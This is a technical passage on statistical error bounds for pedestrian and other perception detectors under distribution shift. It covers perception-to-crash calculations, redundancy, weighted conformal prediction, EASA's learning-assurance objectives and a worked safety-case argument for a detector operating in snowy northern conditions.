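Most of the theorems so far concern whether a model gives the right label for a single input. A detector instead returns a list of boxes, and it can miss a pedestrian, report one who isn't there or put a real one in the wrong place. The company can reduce these errors to a yes-or-no failure, for example by counting an image as a failure if the detector misses anyone within 50 metres or misplaces anyone by more than 50 centimetres. Reweighting and labelled tests work for any failure defined this way, because they only count failures.

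The divergence bound no longer applies after the change, because its proof assumes that two models that each agree with a third also agree with each other. Suppose three detectors place the same pedestrian 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8 metres away. With a tolerance of 50 centimetres, the first and third detectors both agree with the second but not with each other.

An error rate per image also ignores the order of the errors. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations of a car that follows another vehicle and sometimes fails to detect it. Raising the share of frames with a detection prevented more collisions until the share reached about 75%, but not beyond that. Even with a low share, the car could avoid a collision if each run of missed detections was short enough.

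Many perception errors do no harm. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the car's decision, for instance by suppressing an emergency stop. They multiply the rate of such errors by the probability of a traffic situation in which one would cause a collision. Using data from German motorways, they conclude that an average of a million hours between collisions requires a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵.

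Multiplying the two averages assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. Snow makes both more likely, since it hides pedestrians and lengthens braking distances, so the product is too low. Oboril and colleagues recommend separate calculations for different speeds and allow them for different driving conditions, which reduces the problem.

### From missed frames to a crash

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sets out the steps between a detector's test results and a crash rate. Its template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception, connects the safety case for the whole vehicle to the evidence for one component. For each dangerous situation, engineers work out which sequences of misperceptions could cause a crash. They then multiply the frequency of the situation by the probability of such a sequence and by the probability that it ends in a crash.

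In the worked example, a car drives at up to 40 km/h towards a stopped car in a small German city. Its lidar detector runs at ten frames per second. Interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can cause a crash. But the car's tracking software follows objects from frame to frame and drops one only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames out of at most 55. To be cautious, Salay and colleagues assume that every approach with at least 14 missed frames, consecutive or not, ends in a crash.

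In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. Adding margins for 99% confidence raises these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses in separate frames are independent and each has probability p, the probability of a dangerous approach is at most

Σ (from k = 14 to 55) C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)^(55−k),

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The result is about one approach in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and one in 490 for crowded ones. Weighted by how common the scenes are, it is one in 10,000. With one such approach every 500 metres, the bound allows a crash every 5,000 km, or every 125 hours at the speed limit. That is a long way from a million hours.

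The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes than in others, but they account for 89% of this bound because only 67 test frames showed them, which makes the margin large. Adding test frames of crowded scenes would be the easiest way to lower the bound.

The calculated bound is low mainly because of the tracker and the independence assumption. If the formula gave no credit for the tracker and counted any five misses as dangerous, it would give 31% for ordinary scenes instead of 0.001%. Salay and colleagues concede that independence is appropriate only for typical cars, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose the detector never recognises one in every thousand stopped cars. The miss rate per frame rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the crash probability is at least one in a thousand per approach, ten times the calculated bound.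 An assurance case can credit a tracker with bridging short, unrelated gaps in detection, but not with finding a car that the detector never reports.

### What the average hides

The same calculation shows why the company cannot rely on its average miss rate. In the original example, every image contains a pedestrian and only misses count. Suppose that 14 misses in 55 frames are dangerous here too, that each approach takes place in one kind of weather, and that misses are independent within an approach.

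| Condition | Miss rate per frame | Share of northern approaches | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1% | 0.30 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Rain | 3% | 0.15 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Night | 5% | 0.35 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Snow | 12% | 0.20 | 4.6 × 10⁻³ |
| All northern approaches | 4.9% | 1.00 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the company put the average error of 4.9% into the formula, it would get 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 3,000 times too low. Snow causes half of the misses but nearly all of the dangerous approaches. The move north raises the share of approaches in snow from 1% to 20%, which multiplies the average error by two and a half and the danger by twenty.

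A bound on average error allows much higher error within a group, such as images with snow. If the bound is B and a group makes up a share s of the images, the error within the group can be as high as B/s. Snow makes up 20% of the images, so the 9.4% bound from reweighting allows a miss rate of 47% in snow, at which almost every snowy approach would be dangerous. The bound is even weaker for smaller groups. If people in wheelchairs appear in one image in a thousand, a detector could miss all of them and add only 0.1 percentage points to its average error.

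The company needs a separate, fairly tight ceiling on the miss rate for each condition. In an earlier section, labelling a hundred snow images from the north gave a ceiling of 21.6% on the miss rate in snow. At that rate, the formula gives a 29% chance of a dangerous approach, compared with the true 0.46%. The calculated chance rises so steeply with the miss rate that even a moderate margin on the miss rate makes the final figure useless.

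### Targets of one in ten thousand

Safety targets are often 10⁻⁴ per event or lower. The taxiing aircraft described at the start may miss a no-entry sign in only two operations out of 10,000. Bounds that add a measure of shift to the source error cannot reach such figures with realistic amounts of data. With n images from each domain and δ = 0.01, the sampling term in the critic bound of Rosenfeld and Garg is

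√(11.5 / n).

This is 3.4 percentage points for 10,000 images. Reducing it to 10⁻⁴ would take 1.15 billion labelled images from home and as many unlabelled ones from the north. The zero-failure rule reaches the same figure with about 46,000 labelled northern images, if the detector gets every one right.

The additive terms loosen the bound so much because they don't shrink with the error rate. A detector that made no errors on 10,000 home images would still have the full 3.4 points added to its bound. A sharper inequality could reduce the sampling term when every measured rate is close to zero, but the discrepancy would also have to be below 10⁻⁴. This means a critic trained to contradict the detector could succeed on at most one more northern image than home image in every 10,000. Estimated importance weights have the same problem. To keep the allowance for a wrong snow weight below 10⁻⁴,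 the company would have to know that the weight is 20 to within 0.01.

A multiplicative bound requires much less data. Under covariate shift and overlap, the target error is at most the largest weight times the source error. If the largest weight is 20, the company would need 921,000 home images without a failure to support a northern error rate of 10⁻⁴. That is 20 times as many images as a northern test would need, whereas the critic bound needs about 25,000 times as many from each region. The company needs only an upper limit on the weights. If the largest might be 25, the count rises to 1.15 million. But a detector that misses 2% of pedestrians cannot pass such a test on single images, so the company would have to apply the test to whole approaches to a pedestrian.

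Fatal accidents are rarer still. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimate that German drivers travel at least 250 million km per fatality. In their most favourable case, showing directly that a car's perception is safer than that would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames without a fatal failure. Labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's annual economic output. The calculation doesn't account for any shift.

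### How a million frames become ten thousand

How many independent samples a video is worth depends on how strongly the errors in its frames are correlated. Let ρₖ be the correlation between a detector's errors k frames apart. The variance of an error rate measured over many frames is then larger than for independent frames by a factor of about

1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …).

If the correlation falls by 2% with each frame, this factor is about 100, so a million frames give an estimate about as precise as ten thousand independent ones would. At 30 frames per second, the correlation almost vanishes after five seconds. Treating the million frames as independent would make Hoeffding's margin ten times too small.

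Gottschalk and colleagues count independent frames by distance instead. They assume that frames less than a metre apart are highly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres. Under this assumption, which they describe as ad hoc, a million frames recorded at 50 km/h contain about 46,000 independent ones.

Weak correlations that last for a whole drive can reduce the effective sample size just as much. Suppose the company records 100 drives of 10,000 frames each, and the errors in any two frames of the same drive have a correlation of only 0.01, perhaps because of the day's weather or a dirty lens. The effective sample size is then smaller by a factor of 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, so the million frames are again equivalent to about ten thousand independent ones. Recording more frames on the same drives can't raise the effective sample size above ten thousand.

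An effective sample size describes precision, but it doesn't by itself make Hoeffding's inequality valid. To get a guarantee, the company could treat each drive as one trial. If the drives are independent and none of the 100 has a failure, the company can say with 99% confidence that at most 4.5% of drives would have a failure.

### What redundancy can be credited with

Redundancy is the usual way to avoid needing so many trials. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for sensing subsystems that can each support safe driving alone, one of which might use only radar and lidar. If two independent subsystems each fail 1% of the time, both fail together in one case out of 10,000. Showing that each fails less than 1% of the time takes about 530 trials without a failure, compared with 46,000 to test the combined system directly.

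If the failures have a correlation ρ, both subsystems fail together with probability

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to classify small images, varying the data, design and starting values. Even the most diverse networks had correlations close to 0.60. If each network's failure rate p is 1%, that correlation gives a joint failure rate of 0.6%, which is 60 times the rate for independent systems and not much better than the 1% for one network alone. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different simulated sensors helped more, though not enough to achieve the full saving in test data.

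Real sensors also share causes of failure. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers can reduce these by using different sensing principles but cannot eliminate them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that occur before the system combines its sensor data, such as frozen frames, and calibration faults that shift positions while every sensor still appears to work normally.

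A shift can make redundancy less effective even if the weather is the only thing that affects both systems. Suppose a second detector has the same miss rate as the company's under each condition, and their misses are independent within each condition. Both miss a pedestrian in 0.07% of images at home and 0.39% in the north. Each detector's miss rate rises by a factor of two and a half, while the rate of joint misses rises by a factor of more than five. To claim credit for redundancy, the company therefore has to measure how often both systems fail on the same northern scenes, although it had hoped to avoid testing for such rare events.

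### Prediction sets in place of an error rate

One reply to these objections is to replace the error rate with a guarantee from conformal prediction, which gives a range or set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to cases where the distribution of inputs changes.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and the company has m labelled home images that it did not use in training. It records the absolute error on each. Without shift, it finds a threshold that about 90% of these errors do not exceed, and adds and subtracts that threshold from every new estimate. Under covariate shift, it first gives each recorded error a share of the total weight. For a new image x, the share of calibration image i is

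pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / ( w(x₁) + … + w(xₘ) + w(x) ).

The new image has the remaining share, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. The threshold is the smallest value such that errors no larger than it have a total share of at least 1 − α. If covariate shift and overlap hold and the weights are correct, the resulting interval contains the true distance with probability at least 1 − α for any network.

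*Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that the threshold is infinite when the calibration images' combined share is below 1 − α. For a snow image with a weight of 20, this happens with fewer than about 180 calibration images at 90% coverage, and with fewer than about 200,000 at 99.99% coverage. The interval then includes every possible distance, so it is as uninformative as a vacuous bound.

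Coverage is also an average over both new images and calibration samples. An unlucky calibration sample can give lower coverage, and no separate δ accounts for that risk. With 90% coverage in the north, the intervals could be wrong for half of the snow images if they were right for all others. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, without assumptions about the data, a guarantee for every individual input would require intervals of infinite average length. In tests on action recognition and images, Han and colleagues found that good average coverage can hide severe failures in particular classes.

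The method works well when its assumptions hold. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. The target coverage was 90%. On average, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted measurements, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. When the weights were estimated with a domain classifier, average coverage was 91.0%. Coverage varied more between repetitions than without shift, because the weights reduced the effective sample size.

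Five variables are far fewer than the pixels in an image, however, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that correct coverage requires exact or accurate weights even in high dimensions. A real shift can also break the method on data far simpler than images. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Lab-to-Track Thermal Transfer in EV Motorsport Powertrains* (2026) reports a test with a 95% target in which both the driving cycle and the air temperature changed. Coverage was 95.0% in the original conditions and 72.4% in the new ones, and weighting contributed only about 2.3 points of the 72.4%. The two conditions differed by 20°C, so if all the calibration runs took place at the lower temperature, overlap failed and no weights could have corrected the intervals.

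Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, applied weighted conformal prediction to the paths of ships and a simulated robot arm. Their system learns a readable rule that classifies each path, for instance as normal or anomalous, and adjusts the rule with some data from the new conditions. After this adjustment, weighted and ordinary prediction sets performed almost identically, so the experiment is weak evidence for weighting. They also estimated the weights, capped them and left out the share of the weight reserved for the new input, so the original theorem does not cover their procedure.

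For detectors there is a further catch, because an interval around a box says nothing about a pedestrian for whom there is no box. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) leaves a weighted version for driving to future work. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, point out that a guarantee generally covers missed objects only if developers also calibrate the detector's confidence threshold, the score above which it reports an object. They do this with conformal risk control, a related method that limits the expected share of objects missed per image. With n labelled images, it chooses the highest threshold for which

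n/(n + 1) · average share missed + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The detector was allowed to miss 20% of objects. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% in fog, another case where a failure in one condition was not visible in the average. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Calibrating separately for each condition restored the 20% limit, but this requires labelled images from every condition. At night it also produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for them all. Between 11% and 18% of objects did not appear among the detector's candidates at any threshold, so no threshold could have guaranteed a miss rate of 10% under those conditions.

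## What certification guidance and safety cases ask of such bounds

EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, sets an objective (LM-04) in Issue 2 of its concept paper that the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". The paper is non-binding guidance that gives developers and authorities an early view of what EASA is likely to expect, for use until binding rules exist.

### A bound in principle, a test in practice

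The quantity to bound is the gap between E_in, the error computed during development, and E_out, the error in operation. The applicant picks a tolerance ε for this gap and a small probability δ, and has to show that

P( |E_out − E_in| < ε ) > 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the data sets that the developer could have drawn. As an example, EASA prints the VC bound without its constants, the version that gave a gap of 55 percentage points in an earlier section. EASA concedes that for large models such values are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It leaves room for sharper bounds in future, and in the meantime points applicants to bounds from the testing phase, which need a large separate test set.

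So a company could address LM-04 with the kind of ceiling computed in the runway study, using labelled tests alone. Under a related objective, LM-14, the applicant should verify the anticipated bounds on the test set. This is a real check for a bound computed from training data, because the test error could exceed the bound, but a bound computed from the test set will always pass on that same set. To make the check meaningful, the company could compute its ceiling from half of its 10,000 labelled northern images and check it on the other half. This would raise the ceiling only slightly, from 5.4% to about 5.7%.

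Several of EASA's other rules help keep the statistical guarantees valid. EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in service, and a test bound would not cover the changed model anyway. It warns that developers who go back to training after a disappointing test may need a new test set. It also restricts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled training data, to components with low assurance levels, partly because LM-04 and LM-14 are harder to satisfy with this kind of learning.

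None of this covers distribution shift. EASA defines E_out as the error in operation, but the bounds apply to that error only if the operational data resemble the development data, which LM-04 does not establish.

### Where the assumption about shift went

EASA calls the completeness and representativeness of the data a prerequisite for deriving generalization bounds. To check completeness, an applicant might divide the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of ranges of the operating parameters, and count the data points in each box. Data are representative if they are sampled independently from the input space "according to the right distribution".

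A data set can meet one of the two requirements and fail the other. The company's 10,000 home images include all four weather conditions, with about 100 images in snow, so a reviewer who checked only for missing conditions would find them complete for the north, but they are far from representative of it. The chi-square test, one of the tests that EASA suggests, adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the conditions. The home images score about 8,400 against the northern mix, and any score above 11.3 is significant at the 1% level.

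A pass is less informative. Suppose the company collects 100 northern images, and only 10% show snow instead of 20% because its drivers stayed at home in storms. The expected score is about 9, so the sample would usually pass. With 10,000 such images, the score would be about 630 and the sample would fail, but only if the company had correctly forecast 20%. If it had based its forecast on the same drives, it would have written 10%, and the data would match. EASA describes obtaining reliable information about distributions in the ODD as a major difficulty that requires expert judgement in most cases.

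EASA also warns that checks on parameters such as brightness or time of day may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. It suggests a discriminator, a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. Developers can build and check one without labels, which saves work but gives it the same limitation as the domain classifier. It would return the same probability whether the north had snow-covered posts or people in white coats.

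EASA's guidance treats a change of sensor as a defect in the data. Its list of errors to look for includes the bias that arises when developers use one camera for design and another in operation. The guidance also includes snow and fog among the conditions for robustness tests, and covers sensor noise under stability. EASA therefore spreads shift over several objectives, each of which requires evidence that some kind of change is absent or harmless, but none of which requires an estimate of the error after a harmful change.

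### Covering the operating domain

Another objective, DM-08, requires the test data to cover the whole ODD. According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, nobody has determined how an applicant should demonstrate this coverage. The nearest precedent they found, a study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, divided an ODD into combinations of mission and environment and judged the resulting distribution by eye.

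The proposed method merges related parameters, removes combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, and divides what remains into bins. The data are complete only when every remaining combination of bins contains at least one data point. Any empty combination goes on a list of scenarios to run next.

They tried this on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Four of its inputs, divided into 100, 32, 32 and 60 bins, give 6.1 million combinations, and the researchers had 1.97 million rows of data. Their method removed about 60% of the combinations to be checked by using facts about the system, for example that two aircraft far apart in altitude cannot collide within a few seconds. A camera has no such short list of inputs. Even if engineers described its surroundings with only ten parameters at five levels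 each, there would be 9.8 million combinations, and few laws of physics would rule any out.

Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour but not a guarantee of it. One data point per box also gives almost no information about the error rate in that box. If the detector finds the pedestrian in a single image, the 99%-confidence upper bound on its miss rate under those conditions is 99%.

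Coverage also conflicts with representativeness, because filling every box means that rare cases make up a much larger share of the data than they do in operation. The company can satisfy both requirements by keeping the extra snow images and weighting each condition by its expected share in the north. This is the calculation from the section on reweighting, but here it corrects an imbalance the company created on purpose.

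For a few systems, engineers can show correctness without assuming anything about the input distribution. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA, because no finite test set can certify correctness over a large input space. That is true of correctness on every input, but a bound on the error rate is a weaker claim. Collision-avoidance systems such as ACAS X choose their advice from precalculated tables, which are too large for current certified hardware, so developers compress them with neural networks. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe the Safety Net as a hybrid design that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. If engineers can check every entry in the table, a shift in how often each one occurs cannot invalidate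 the result. This approach does not extend to systems such as pedestrian detectors, which have no table to check against.

### What EASA's research project found

EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to study how applicants could meet these objectives. According to EASA, the study ran from May 2022 to May 2024 and had a budget of €1.475 million. The conclusions in the final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), are the contractors' own and do not bind EASA.

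They computed several generalization bounds for small models on small data sets, and then for three aviation tasks. The first is transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong. The second is finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third is using a neural network to reproduce the decision tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

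The MLEAP Consortium found that some bounds for moderately sized networks were precise and gave confidence that the behaviour seen on the test data would persist, but the computed bounds for deep networks were "inconclusive". The consortium also warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalization, so a developer who used them to choose between networks would tend to pick the worse one. This further weakens the view that theory can at least guide design.

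These bounds concern new data of the same kind. To find ways of showing that data are of the right kind, the consortium reviewed more than 80 methods and other references and tested the most promising on tabular and image data. It had identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but no tool it tested could isolate even a subset of them. It found the tools helpful for organising an assessment, but experts still have to carry it out. According to the final report, a basic obstacle to a better tool is that estimating representativeness objectively would require knowing the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena in question, which would already leave an applicant little to estimate.

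The MLEAP Consortium concludes that guarantees are difficult to give because the bounds depend on assumptions about data quality, and it recommends supplementing the bounds with hypothesis tests, simulation, conformal prediction and error analysis. This is sensible, but most of these methods depend on the same assumptions. Ordinary conformal prediction, for example, loses its coverage guarantee under the same shift that invalidates the bound. Error analysis can also show which 5% of cases a 95% accurate system gets wrong, which the bound does not.

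### Rules and standards in 2025 and 2026

Since then EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with what it calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. These respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include an appropriate level of accuracy and data that are sufficiently representative and reflect the geographical setting in which the system will operate. The requirements do not mention generalization bounds, so whether LM-04 becomes binding depends on EASA's final specifications.

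Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA intends to limit how critical the first approved AI systems may be. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how the applicant selected representative data, how it verified generalization, and how it will detect data drift once the system is in service. An applicant could answer these three questions with tests and argument, without a theorem about shift.

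The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for the process of developing aeronautical products that contain AI (ARP6983 in America, ED-324 in Europe). *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that EUROCAE still listed it as a draft on 2 October, with publication due on 31 December 2026. According to Werner and colleagues, it treats the ODD of a machine-learned component much as EASA does. Until it is published, a company cannot cite it as a reason to accept or reject any particular bound.

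The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing assurance methods. It favours starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning, but contains no equivalent of LM-04. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), likewise recommends that early applications use large, high-quality data sets and models that stay fixed within a defined ODD. This advice covers data and design, so the company would still have to choose its own evidence for the error rate.

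Road vehicle standards emphasize tests and argument. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, as when a detector misses a pedestrian in snow. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones. They also set validation targets, such as a distance to drive without a hazardous event, and the zero-failure rule can turn that distance into a statistical claim. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for components that use AI. It calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence about the data, the tests and the measures that apply during operation. A shift bound could be part of that evidence, but neither document prescribes one.

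### A safety case that stays in the simulator

The published safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, is an example of such an argument. SMIRK combines a radar with a camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians. Under the AMLAS process, developers assess whether their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, in a deliberately minimal ODD. To support the claim that the test data match this domain, its developers generated their images in the same simulator, varying the conditions that the ODD allows.

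The SMIRK safety case contains no shift bound and has little need for one within the simulator, because the same camera model renders the training images, the test images and the scenes that SMIRK meets in operation. The developers also added a detector that makes SMIRK ignore camera detections that look unlike its training data. They present the system and its safety case as a research demonstrator, not as a case for driving on real roads.

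The argument would not hold for a real car. Moving from the simulator to the road would change the camera, the pedestrians and the weather together, and pixel weights could not correct for this because rendered images and photographs do not overlap. The developers would need labelled images from real roads, and the simulator would then be useful mainly for scenes too dangerous to stage.

### An argument for the northern detector

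An argument for the pedestrian detector that does involve a shift might start from the same setup as the original example, where every image contains a pedestrian and only misses count as errors.

**Claim.** In the northern operating domain, the detector misses the pedestrian in at most 10% of images, if the four assumptions below hold.

The weighted miss rate on 10,000 labelled home images is 4.9%. With a largest weight of 20, Bernstein's inequality gives an upper bound of 9.4% at 99% confidence.

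| Assumption | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test images are independent, and the detector and camera have not changed since the test | One image per approach, from separate drives; configuration records | All the snow images come from one afternoon; a supplier replaces the camera |
| The north has 30% clear days, 15% rain, 35% night and 20% snow | Weather records, traffic counts and a year of unlabelled northern images | A winter with 30% snow and 20% clear days, which raises the ceiling to 12.3% |
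| Miss rates under each condition are the same as at home | 100 labelled northern images at night with 5 misses, and 100 in snow with 12 | Pedestrians who are harder to see, such as people in white coats |
| Every northern image belongs to one of the four conditions | Limits of the ODD; a review of the images that look least like home | Fog in 1% of images, which could raise the ceiling to 10.3% |

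Assurance engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. A defeater can break the argument without making the claim false. If the detector misses 25% of pedestrians in northern snow, the third assumption is wrong and the 9.4% no longer follows, but the true error is 7.5%, still within the claim. If the other rates are as expected, the claim is false only if the snow miss rate exceeds 37.5%. The hundred labelled snow images put that rate at no more than 21.6%, so they support the claim even if the assumption is only roughly true.

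The third row's evidence is also the expensive kind, 200 labelled images from the north. If the company had instead labelled 200 random northern images and found ten misses, the exact binomial ceiling would be 9.8% at 99% confidence. That is almost the same as the ceiling from reweighting, and it requires no weights or comparison between regions. The company would still have to show that the images were independent and represented the whole period of operation.

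With the longer argument, the company can compute the weighted ceiling before it has any northern labels and recompute it when the forecast changes. But a reviewer who sees only the 9.4% figure should ask why the company did not label 200 random images.

### Four uses for a bound

An upper bound on the error rate, calculated from a random sample of labelled images from the north, is direct evidence for the claim. The safety case can state the bound, its confidence level and how the company drew the sample.

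The 9.4% ceiling from reweighting is justified only under its assumptions, so every later document that uses it has to state them. An engineer who copies the figure into a hazard calculation without them makes an unconditional claim that the bound does not support. Regulators already treat approvals as conditional on the ODD, so an approval for clear weather does not extend to snow.

A bound that is too loose or too doubtful to support a claim can still be a reason to collect data. Two examples are the divergence ceiling of 42% and a critic's ceiling that rises when new images arrive. Neither gives a believable error rate, but the company can use both to direct its labelling budget to images of snow and night. In a safety case, they belong in the account of how the company chose its data.

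The company can also use a bound to decide what to monitor after approval. The forecast of 20% snow is the easiest assumption to monitor, because weather records and unlabelled images show the actual share. If the extra snow replaces clear days and the miss rates stay the same, the ceiling passes 10% when snow exceeds about 22% of images, which is a narrow margin for a northern winter. With the improved home test set from the section on reweighting, in which the company replaced 900 clear-day images with snow images, the ceiling would not pass 10% until snow reached about 47%. Better test data make the claim valid for a wider range of winters, which may matter more to the company than a lower ceiling for an average winter.

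The company must decide in advance how to respond to exceeding the limit, such as by disabling the function in snow until it has tested the function on more images. It must also keep labelling some of the images it collects, because a monitor that counts snowy images would not detect that more of the pedestrians in them were wearing white.
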